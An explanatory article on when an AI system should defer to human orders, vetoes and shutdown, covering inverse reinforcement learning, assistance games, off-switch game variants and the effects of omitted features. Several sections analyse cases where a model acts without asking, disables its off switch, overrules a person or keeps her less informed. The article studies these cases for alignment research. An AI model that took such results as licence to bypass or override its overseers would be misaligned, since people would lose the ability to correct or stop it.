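# When an AI should defer because its model of human preferences may be wrong

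## How a machine infers preferences, and where its model can be wrong

In research on AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want, *deference* means following a person's order, correction or veto even when it conflicts with the system's own estimate of what she wants. People can rarely write down everything they want, so engineers build systems that infer it from behaviour, such as the routes a person drives, the instructions she gives, or when she pushes a robot's arm aside. Eventually such a system receives an order that seems mistaken given the preferences it has inferred. The person may have slipped, in which case ignoring the order would serve her better. Or the order may be right, and the estimate wrong because the system has no representation of something she cares about.

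Most of what researchers know about when an AI should defer comes from small mathematical models with one human and one robot, where "robot" means any autonomous system. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) give two everyday examples in *Should Robots be Obedient?* A self-driving car should yield when its owner takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident.

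### Rewards built from features

A reward function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes better. Nobody can list all outcomes one by one, so the usual simplification describes each of them by a few *features*, measurable properties such as time taken or distance from a person, and adds these up with weights:

R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, φ is the list of d feature values and θ is the list of weights. The designer chooses the features in advance, so the system learns only the weights. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng explicitly assume that the reward is a linear combination of *known* features.

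In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) inferred taxi drivers' preferences from over 100,000 miles of GPS traces, collected from 25 drivers around Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate or number of hard left turns, and fitted the weights that best accounted for the routes the drivers took. On trips not used for fitting, the predicted route shared about 79% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route. The counts covered only road type, speed, lanes and turns, so if a driver avoided a street because of its potholes, the model would have represented this, if at all, as a slight dislike of one of those four features.

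### From choices to weights

Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumed that the behaviour was optimal. That assumption is too strong, since people make mistakes. It also leaves too many possible reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal.

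Most later work assumes a *noisily rational* human, who picks better options with exponentially higher probability. For a single choice among actions the formula is

P(a | s, θ) = exp(θᵀφ(s, a)/β) / Σ exp(θᵀφ(s, a′)/β)

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person. When consequences unfold over several steps, the long-run value of the action replaces the immediate reward. The noise level β sets how random the choices are. Take two options whose rewards differ by 1. At β = 0.25 the person picks the better one about 98% of the time, at β = 1 about 73%, and at β = 4 about 56%, not much better than a coin. This is Milli and colleagues' use of the letter. Several other papers use β for the inverse, so that a large value marks a careful human.

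The probabilities depend only on the ratio θ/β, so doubling both the weights and the noise doesn't change them. Observed choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a person with strong preferences who chooses noisily from one with mild preferences who chooses more consistently. IRL theory still works within this model. For example, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an expert whose noise level differs from the assumed one as an expert with a rescaled reward.

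The same formula covers more than demonstrations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats comparisons, physical corrections, spoken instructions and even the off switch as choices from a set of options, which is often unstated. Someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so her choice indicates that she prefers the robot's motion up to that moment, followed by standing still, to the whole motion it had planned. The robot can learn from this to avoid the same motion next time. An order is likewise a choice among the orders she might have given. Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential form. Of all the ways of choosing whose average reward is within a fixed margin of the best, it has the maximum entropy, so it adds no further assumptions.

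With the formula in hand there are two common ways to get from choices to weights. A *maximum-likelihood robot* acts on the weights under which the choices seen so far are most probable, which is how Ziebart and colleagues fitted their taxi drivers. The other way is Bayesian. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function before any evidence, and multiply it by the probability of the observed choices:

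P(θ | choices) ∝ P(θ) × P(choices | θ)

The result, called the posterior, is a probability distribution over the candidate reward functions. To choose a plan, the robot needs only the mean of this distribution. Expected reward is linear in the reward function, so the plan with the highest expected reward across the posterior is also the best plan for the mean reward function. A system that acts this way is a *posterior-mean robot*.

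*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a toy example of inferring preferences from behavior. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot starts out with θ equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She first makes two items herself. Suppose she makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. If the robot sees her make two staples, its posterior for θ becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with mean 1/6. The robot can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. At θ = 1/6 these are worth 75, 15 and 50 to her, so it makes staples. Maximum likelihood gives no single estimate of θ here, because every θ below 1/3 makes her choice certain.

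### The assistance game

The person in that example makes one of each item over a range of θ values because the robot is watching. If she cared only about her own two items, she would do this only when θ was exactly one half.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their framework around this interaction. An *assistance game*, which they call *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. The starting situation and θ are drawn at random from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At each step both players observe the situation, act, and see what the other did. The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Because it does this instead of copying the preferences it infers, a robot that observes its owner every morning should learn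 that she wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

In the optimal solution of the office-supplies game, the person makes one of each item whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples would be worth 1.02 to her and a mixed pair 1.00, so she gives up 0.02 by making the pair. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to the pair by making 50 of each, worth 50. The rules don't require her to teach the robot, but because they share a reward, both benefit when she teaches and it learns. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot estimated the reward more accurately and performed better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones.

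The optimal solution assumes that the human and robot can agree on a joint strategy in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is infeasible with real people. Computation has also limited the approach. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier experiments had mostly used around ten or fewer possible reward parameters. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proposes learning dynamics for communication games, a subclass of assistance games, but still treats the general problem of designing learning algorithms that provably play assistance games optimally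 as open.

The game matters for deference because the robot treats an order as evidence about θ, the person's preferences. The optimal robot's action depends only on the current situation and its belief about θ, so once that belief is firm enough, one more order may not change what the robot does. If the belief is right, the robot protects the person from her own mistaken orders.

### Which hypothesis, or any of them?

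A *preference model* comprises the reward functions the system treats as possible, its beliefs over them, and its account of how a reward function produces behaviour. Within such a model, a robot may be uncertain whether its owner cares more about speed or about keeping cups away from the laptop, and observing a few more of the owner's choices will resolve this. A model is *misspecified* when no setting of its parameters matches the truth, and then further choices can at best identify the least bad candidate. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) distinguish the question of which hypothesis is correct from the question of whether any of them is. They point out that methods that keep a full probability distribution over objectives still address only the first question.

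Bayes' rule can make a robot confident in one hypothesis even when all its hypotheses fit the evidence badly. Suppose a robot starts with two equally probable hypotheses, then receives an order that had probability 0.5 under the first and 0.05 under the second. The first hypothesis now has a probability of about 91%. It would also reach 91% if the order's probabilities were 0.01 and 0.001, although the order would then be very surprising under both hypotheses. The rule divides by the total so that the posterior probabilities sum to one, and this division discards the information that both hypotheses fitted badly.

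Misspecification is also distinct from ambiguity, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats the two separately. Several reward functions may produce exactly the same behaviour, so ambiguity would remain even if the account of human choice were perfect.

A preference model can go wrong in four places. The first is its features, which limit what the weights can express. An *omitted feature* is something the person cares about that the model does not contain, and learning more about the other weights will not add it.

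The machine's model of how people choose can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate list two well-documented ways people depart from the standard model. People discount the future hyperbolically, which makes them impatient about the near term in a way the usual exponential discounting cannot reproduce, and they are often sensitive to risk where the models assume they are neutral. A person who is teaching, like the paperclip maker, also breaks the assumption that she is just doing her best at the task. Skalse and Abate doubt that any behavioural model will be free of such errors. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer both the reward and how people choose at once, so learning the two together is not an easy solution.

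The prior is a subtler case. Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different problems, such as one under which most situations carry negligible reward. If a lopsided prior still gives the true weights some probability, enough evidence will correct it, so it is not strictly misspecified, though it can do harm in the meantime. No amount of evidence can correct a prior that gives the true weights zero probability. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, name an inaccurate prior as one reason a CIRL system may ignore instructions, including instructions meant to correct the prior.

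Last, the system may be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

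*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether a person has a true utility function for the robot to estimate. If her values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, she has none, and a robot that is uncertain only about which function she has is uncertain about the wrong thing. Adding features to its model would not solve this problem. Assistance games assume that such a function exists, so their results about deference hold only as far as that assumption does.

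### Orders, stops and questions

Different forms of deference require different things of the machine. In Milli and colleagues' model, the human orders a particular action at each step and the robot then chooses what to do. Its *obedience rate* is the probability that it does what she ordered. To follow an order, the robot must understand it and be able to carry it out, but need not agree with it. A robot may obey an order without learning from it, leaving its weights unchanged, or it may revise its weights after an order and still decline to carry it out.

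A machine needs less understanding to accept a stop, since the person need not say what she would prefer instead. Carey and Everitt call a system obedient if it shuts down with probability 1 whenever the human requests it. Soares and colleagues introduced a broader notion, *corrigibility*, in 2015. A corrigible system also avoids deceiving its programmers, repairs its shutdown button or tells them if the button breaks, and preserves their ability to correct it later.

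A system can also ask before acting. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow or stop it. Asking takes some of the person's time and attention, but it lets her decide before the robot acts.

### A robot carrying a cup

Bobu and colleagues worked with a robot arm that moved cups from a shelf to a table. Its model had three features: the efficiency of the motion, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. One of their simulated demonstrations kept the cup away from the person's body, a behavior that the three features could not represent.

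A simplified version of that case, with invented numbers, has two paths. The direct path takes 1 unit of time, and the detour the person orders takes 2. Each unit of time lowers her reward by 1. The cup's clearance from her body is 0 on the direct path and 2 on the detour, and each unit of clearance raises her reward by 1. The robot's model includes time but not clearance.

| | Direct path | Ordered detour |
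|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 1 | 2 |
| Clearance from the body | 0 | 2 |
| Reward in the robot's model | −1 | −2 |
| True reward | −1 | 0 |

By the robot's estimate the direct path is better by 1. In truth the detour is better by 1.

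## What a machine gains by letting a person decide

The robot carrying the cup estimates that it should take the direct path, and nothing in its model can reveal the mistake. The person beside it can see the problem at once, so the robot could show her the plan and give her a chance to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game to work out when a robot gains by giving a person that chance, even if it expects to be right.

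### Three moves and a veto

The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can bypass her and act at once, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can also switch itself off, for a payoff of 0, or wait for her to allow or stop the action.

| Robot's move | Payoff if she would stop it | Payoff if she would allow it |
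|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for her decision | 0 | U |

The human and the robot receive the same payoff, as in any assistance game. The zero can stand for the payoff of whatever follows a veto. In the cup example, a veto leads to the detour, so U is the advantage of the direct path over the detour. The robot estimates U at 1, but its true value is −1.

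Suppose first that the person is rational and allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then pays U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative, which is the better of the two results every time. Acting at once also pays U when U is negative, and switching off forgoes U when it is positive. Since waiting does at least as well for every value of U, it does at least as well on average, whatever the robot believes. The deference incentive D, the expected value of waiting minus that of the best alternative, is

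D = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) ≥ 0

If the robot gives any probability to both U > 0 and U < 0, D is strictly positive. Waiting is better than acting by the expected harm that her veto prevents, and better than switching off by the expected benefit that her permission allows. D is the smaller of these two amounts.

High confidence shrinks the gain from asking but doesn't remove it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. If the assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, booking outright is worth 10 on average. Alice would approve with probability 60%, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure that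 she wants the hotel. Booking outright is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the gain from asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The robot gains from waiting only if her answer is connected to U. If lightning switched the robot off with a fixed probability, regardless of U, waiting would never have a higher expected value than the better of acting and stopping.

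A robot that is certain of U learns nothing about it from the person's answer, so waiting for that answer is optimal only if she never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's estimate of what it should do is quite reliable, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

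### When the person makes mistakes

For a noisily rational person with noise level β, choosing between U and 0, the probability that she permits the action is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The deference incentive becomes D = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0), and it can now be negative.

If the robot's belief about U is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, D splits into two readable terms. The step that does it is an identity for Gaussian variables, often called Stein's lemma. For any smooth function f, E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)], where f′ is the slope of f. Putting π in place of f gives the value of waiting:

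E[πU] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]

When μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting it leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the probability that she vetoes. When μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. That leaves σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π], and E[π] is the probability that she permits. In both cases |μ| comes with the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this event a correction, C, so one formula covers both:

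D = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

The term |μ|Pr(C) is the expected loss from her corrections if she made them at random. Each correction would replace the robot's best guess with an alternative worth |μ| less on average.

The other term is the gain from the person's decisions not being random. The slope π′ measures how much more readily she permits an action when it is slightly better for her. If she tosses a coin, the slope is zero and so is the gain. For a noisily rational person, π′ equals π(1 − π)/β, which is small if she is very noisy, or if her answer is so predictable that it carries little information. The term includes the factor σ² because her answer is more useful when the robot is more uncertain.

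The exact point at which waiting stops paying came nine years later. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that with Gaussian beliefs and a noisily rational human, D is zero or more if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

For positive μ, D is the average of −U/(1 + exp(U/β)) over the robot's belief. Agrawal and colleagues factor out exp(−U/2β). Multiplying the Gaussian by this factor moves its centre from μ to μ − σ²/(2β), and the remaining function is odd. The sign of D therefore depends only on whether the new centre is above or below zero. The case of negative μ follows by symmetry.

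### How an omitted feature changes the answer

Suppose a robot with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 faces a person with β = 1, and its model omits a feature she cares about, such as the cup's distance from her body. A robot with the right features and the same evidence would be less sure of U, because it would not know how much weight she gives to that distance. If the feature is as likely to favour the action as to count against it, μ stays at 1 and the variances add. If the omitted feature's contribution to U has a standard deviation of about 1.94, σ² rises from 0.25 to 4 and σ from 0.5 to 2.

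The averages of π and π′ have no simple formula, but numerical integration gives them:

| | Believed: σ = 0.5 | Correct: σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope, E[π′] | 0.192 | 0.1405 |
| Credit, σ²E[π′] | 0.25 × 0.192 = 0.048 | 4 × 0.1405 = 0.562 |
| Cost, \|μ\|Pr(C) | 0.279 | 0.352 |
| D | −0.23 | +0.21 |
| Expected value of acting | 1 | 1 |
| Expected value of waiting | 0.77 | 1.21 |

The robot acts, although with the correct σ it should have waited. The threshold from Agrawal and colleagues gives the same result, since at μ = 1 and β = 1 the break-even σ is √2, or about 1.41, which lies between the believed and correct values. Replacing the believed σ with the correct one makes the slope smaller and corrections more frequent. Both changes weaken the case for waiting, but the sixteenfold rise in σ² outweighs them.

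The robot would also badly underestimate the probability of harm with the cup. With σ = 0.5, the probability that the action does any harm is 2.3%, and the probability that U is −1 or lower is about 3 in 100,000. With σ = 2, these are 31% and 16%. The robot can't detect this error from the calculation itself, because −0.23 is the right answer for the σ it has.

If the person never erred, D would be 0.004 with the believed σ and 0.40 with the correct one. The robot would wait in both cases, so the omitted feature would do no damage in the game as stated. But with the believed σ, the robot would expect to gain so little from asking that any penalty above 0.004, such as one for a moment's delay, would make it act without asking.

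### The cost of too much doubt

Setting σ high to allow for omitted features can also reduce what the robot earns, as the same table shows. If the correct σ is 0.5 and the designer sets it to 2, the robot waits and earns 0.77 instead of the 1 it would have earned by acting. The person vetoes the action 28% of the time although it is harmful only 2.3% of the time, so most of her vetoes are mistakes. In this example, too much doubt reduces the robot's earnings about as much as too much confidence does.

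Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured this loss in a simulation. A designer builds a robot for a population of customers whose values of U follow a Gaussian distribution. Each customer gives the robot a noisy signal of her own U, and the designer can make the robot less certain by programming it to treat the signals as noisier than they are. Average value was highest when the robot's σ matched that of the correct Bayesian posterior. When the robot was less certain than that, D kept rising but average value fell.

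The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. A person with a veto can reject a bad proposal, but the robot must still choose what to propose, and it chooses badly when it is very unsure what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. They advise designers to represent the uncertainty accurately, which is hard when the model omits a feature, because the designer then doesn't know what the correct posterior is.

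### Other kinds of mistake

The noisily rational formula used so far makes the person's mistakes rare when the stakes are high. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allow any pattern of errors and any belief about U. The person has only two options, so an error means choosing the worse one. They therefore model a person who sometimes errs as a rational player who, with some probability, maximises the opposite of her own utility.

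Five numbers then settle what the robot should do. Let p be the probability that the action is beneficial, g its average benefit when it is, and h its average harm when it isn't. Let r₊ be the probability that she permits a beneficial action and r₋ the probability that she vetoes a harmful one. Then

value of acting = p g − (1 − p) h

value of waiting = p r₊ g − (1 − p)(1 − r₋) h

Waiting is better than acting when the expected harm the person prevents, (1 − p) r₋ h, is larger than the expected benefit she blocks, p (1 − r₊) g. Waiting must also be worth more than 0, the value of switching off. Otherwise, the robot should switch itself off.

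Suppose an action has a 90% chance of a benefit of 2 and a 10% chance of a harm of 10, and the person judges correctly 90% of the time. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 on average, and waiting for her decision is worth 1.52. If the possible harm is only 1, acting is worth 1.7 and waiting 1.61, so the robot should no longer ask her. It also matters which kind of error she makes. Someone who blocks half of all good actions and every bad one is a poor judge overall, but when the possible harm is 10, waiting for her is still worth 0.9, slightly more than acting.

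An omitted feature distorts both p and h. In the Gaussian example, the robot believes the action has a 2.3% chance of being harmful, with an average harm of 0.19 when it is. The correct figures are 31% and 1.28. The formula works for any belief, but the robot has to use its own beliefs, even when they are wrong.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that a person who minimises her own utility is an odd model of human error, and that the robot in this version never learns what she prefers. They instead model the problem as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message to the other. The person's message is a set of comparisons, such as "I like risotto with this much butter better than with that much". The robot uses them to infer her utility function and its own uncertainty about that function,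 then decides whether to try a new recipe, keep the old one or leave the choice to her.

"The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proves that if the person is rational, a robot does at least as well by deferring to her as by acting without asking or switching itself off. If she errs and the robot has no uncertainty about her utility, deferring is never optimal, even when the robot's estimate of her utility is wrong. A robot therefore needs some uncertainty for deferring to a person who errs to be optimal, but uncertainty isn't sufficient, because she may err too often.

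Benavoli and colleagues checked this in 1,000 simulations, each with a random utility function and 30 noisy comparisons. They gave the same comparisons to four versions of the robot. One kept only the most probable utility function, much as a maximum-likelihood robot does, and never deferred. The other three represented uncertainty and sometimes deferred. Their results differed only slightly between a crude approximation and a more exact one that took more computation. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty.

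That is good advice, but it doesn't cover features that the model omits. The simulated utilities came from the same family of functions that the robots assumed. In the risotto example, every ingredient except butter is fixed, so a robot could have a careful distribution over her taste in butter and no uncertainty about salt.

In the signalling game, if every message lowers the person's payoff, a robot that is certain of her utility never defers, even if she is perfectly rational, because asking requires one more message. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest that a person who values the off switch shouldn't penalise a robot for consulting her. They also show that she has no reason to misreport her preferences, since the robot is working for her, although a misleading message could help her in a single round if she knows she is about to choose wrongly. They leave the proof for repeated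 play to future work. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends the approach by adding a shutdown instruction to every option, and requires her preferences about the task and about shutdown to be independent of each other.

A person may also have to supervise several machines at once. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager with β = 1 can stop either. Each agent estimates that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, with σ = 1 for both. Since 0.48 is below the threshold of σ²/(2β) = 0.5, either agent would wait if the other were off.

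If both campaigns run, however, they split one budget 40/60, and the joint value is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times that of the second. If the second agent launches without asking, the first agent's campaign changes the outcome by 0.4 times the difference between the two values. This change has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the threshold is 0.16. The uncertainty has shrunk much more than the expected gain, so the first agent launches too. The second agent reasons in the same way, and in the only stable outcome neither consults the manager. When the campaigns' values add up instead, agents that would wait if acting alone also wait when both are present.

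### A person who sees less than the machine

In all these versions the person knows what the action is worth to her. In practice a machine may have information about the situation that she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), give each player private information and look for the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff. The person in their game is rational, there is no penalty for asking her, and both players know the rules.

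In their main example, a user wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant writes the code and knows whether it is legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
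| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. On version 1.0 the average payoff from running the code is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is +2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so she agrees on version 2.0 and refuses on 1.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is the best possible. Under this policy the assistant bypasses a rational user half of the time, and she is better off on average.

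Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer at no loss if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, which covers the original off-switch game. They also prove that it never needs to defer if the person knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. Between these extremes, deference can fall as the person learns more. In a variant of the game with three software versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always ask when the user can see only the first digit. When she can see the full version number, it should run one type of code without asking, because she can now use a hint about which type of code it is, and the assistant can give her that hint by asking about only one type.

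Letting the machine send a message first can reduce deference, even though it seems an obvious remedy. The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves this with an example in which the machine sees one of three situations and the person sees one of four. The table shows a rescaled version, with all twelve combinations equally likely. The two −3 entries in the last column would be −4 in an exact rescaling. Using −3 breaks the tie that −4 would create between acting alone in C and always deferring when the machine has two messages.

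| Person sees | Machine sees A | Machine sees B | Machine sees C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −40 | −3 |
| 2 | −40 | 20 | −3 |
| 3 | −40 | −40 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Without messages, the machine should always defer. The person then permits the action only when she sees 4, and the expected payoff is 10. If the machine instead acted alone in C and deferred in A and B, the expected payoff would be 9.83.

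With two messages, the machine uses one for A and one for B, because confusing them leads to a large loss. The person can then safely permit the action in more cases. If the machine also defers in C, it has to reuse one of these messages, and the person can't tell C from the case that shares its message. Acting alone in C risks a loss of only 3 and keeps both messages clear. The machine earns 13.17 this way, compared with 13.08 if it always defers. With three messages, it can report everything it sees, so it should again always defer, which earns 13.67.

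The person does better with two messages than with none, even though the machine consults her less. So a designer who wants both a high payoff and constant deference needs a channel that can carry everything relevant the machine knows. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead changes the machine's objective, ranking a separate utility for deference above the reward for the task. This guarantees that the machine accepts correction in a single round of this game.

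Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the person can be objectionable even when it maximises her payoff in the model, because that payoff may omit features she cares about. The assistant's 1.75 depends on the table of payoffs, and a user who must approve every deletion can object for reasons the table leaves out. Garber and colleagues also find that if the person ignores what a request reveals about the machine's information, telling her more can lower the payoff, which could give the machine a reason to keep her less informed. They don't know how often such situations arise outside constructed examples.

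### Why deference is not guaranteed

One of Neth's two objections to the original theorem concerns the claim that information is always worth having. I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for an agent that maximises expected utility, learns at no cost and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. But designers may want machines that give extra weight to the worst case or use ranges of probabilities, and such machines can rationally turn down free information. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, and a machine that recognises that its updating might fail will sometimes do better to avoid learning, even if it maximises expected utility.

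Neth's other argument keeps all of Good's assumptions but allows Alice's answer to be misleading. The assistant might mishear her, or she might deceive herself about what she wants. In the earlier example, the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her. If she has a probability ε of rejecting a hotel she would like or approving one she wouldn't, the value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε. Booking without asking is still worth 40, so the assistant should stop asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

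How alarming this is depends on the prior and on the kind of mistake. In the first hotel example, where the assistant has more doubt and U lies between −40 and 60, asking is worth 18 − 26ε and beats booking until ε reaches about 31%. Neth also assumes that Alice is equally likely to err whether she would love the hotel or barely like it. If her mistakes followed the noisily rational formula instead, most of them would occur when she was close to indifferent and little was at stake. With U between −10 and 90, the assistant should then keep asking as long as she errs less than about 8% of the time. Neth is right that the theorem gives no guarantee in either case, since a sufficiently confident prior can make any given error rate too high.

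An assistant that declines to defer may still listen to Alice's answer. At ε = 2%, it would book the hotel whatever she said, so hearing her answer would not change the expected value, but letting her answer decide would lower it to 39.68. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the related problem that a robot with other sources of information about the human's preferences may do best to disable the off switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists calibrated uncertainty, a sufficiently rational human and the absence of such sources as conditions of the result, and cites Ryan Carey's finding that the result can also fail if the prior is wrong. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result first assumes the machine is already trying to maximise the human's utility, and getting a machine to do that is an unsolved problem.

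Neth accepts that a machine with a reasonable prior shouldn't always defer to signals that may mislead it. If Alice's rejection is more likely to be a slip than a real objection, overruling it serves her. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify a person's preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth takes another case from Russell, a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. A machine whose model has no feature for the colour of the sky will be confident in the plan, and if it also allows for some error in people's answers, it might go ahead without asking.

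## How missing and extra features change obedience

The off-switch game takes the robot's belief about the person as given. In practice the robot must form that belief by observing her, and a feature missing from its model can distort the belief from the first observation onwards. Milli and colleagues study a robot that learns only from a person's orders, and ask how often it obeys and what she gains or loses when it doesn't.

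### The supervision game

Each round presents a new situation with several possible actions. The person orders one of them, and the robot revises its estimate of her weights θ before it chooses. Her order affects the situation only through the robot's action. Because each situation doesn't depend on what happened in the last, the robot has no reason to experiment and can pick the action with the highest expected reward in the current round. Milli and colleagues also define a version in which actions have lasting effects, but they analyse the simpler game.

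They track the obedience rate O and the *autonomy advantage* A, which is the expected reward from the robot's own choice minus the expected reward from following the order:

Oₙ = P(robot's action in round n = order)

Aₙ = E[R(robot's action) − R(order)]

A robot that follows every order has O = 1 and A = 0. Obeying always contributes zero to A, so by this measure a robot can help or harm the person only by disobeying her. A has the opposite sign convention from the deference incentive D, which is positive when the robot should let her decide.

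In this version of the cup example, the robot's model includes clearance from the body, and the robot has learned her weights exactly. The detour is worth 0 to her and the direct path −1. At β = 2 she orders the detour 62% of the time and the direct path, by mistake, the other 38%. The robot always takes the detour, so its obedience rate is 62%. A is 0.38 because the robot saves her 1 unit in 38% of rounds.

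### With the right model, autonomy doesn't lose on average

The posterior-mean robot chooses the action with the highest expected reward given all the orders so far, including the latest. The ordered action is always one of its options, so it disobeys only when another action has a higher expected reward. On average, it therefore does at least as well as a robot that follows every order. This is the paper's first theorem. A is never negative, and it is zero in every round only if the robot always obeys.

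The guarantee is an average over people drawn from the robot's prior and over the orders they give, so someone with unusual tastes can lose out even if the prior describes the population perfectly. The proof also requires the robot's expected reward to be the expectation of the person's true reward. If the person cares about a feature outside the model, the robot maximises the wrong reward and the guarantee no longer holds.

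Milli and colleagues also prove that the posterior-mean robot is fully obedient if and only if the person is rational. If she always orders the best action, and the robot models her that way, each order eliminates every θ under which another action would have been better. The current order is then best under every remaining θ, so it is also best under their average, and the robot obeys. If she sometimes errs, and the prior doesn't exclude her true weights, the robot's estimate converges to them and it eventually recognises and overrules one of her mistakes, so blind obedience is optimal only if she never makes any.

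That argument uses a more general theorem about any robot whose estimate converges to the true θ, including the maximum-likelihood robot. Once the estimate is right, the robot always takes the best action, so it obeys the person only when her order is the best action. Its obedience rate therefore approaches the probability that an order is optimal. A approaches the average loss from her mistakes, which is the most that autonomy could gain. In the cup example these limits are the 62% and 0.38 above. The theorem requires the estimate to equal θ with probability approaching 1, but an estimate of continuous weights only gets close. This makes little practical difference, since a close estimate picks the wrong action only when two actions are nearly tied.

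In the paper's simulations, the maximum-likelihood robot starts out obedient and becomes less so as it learns. This decline is a good sign if the robot's model is correct, but a wrong model can also cause it, and the obedience rate alone doesn't show which is the case.

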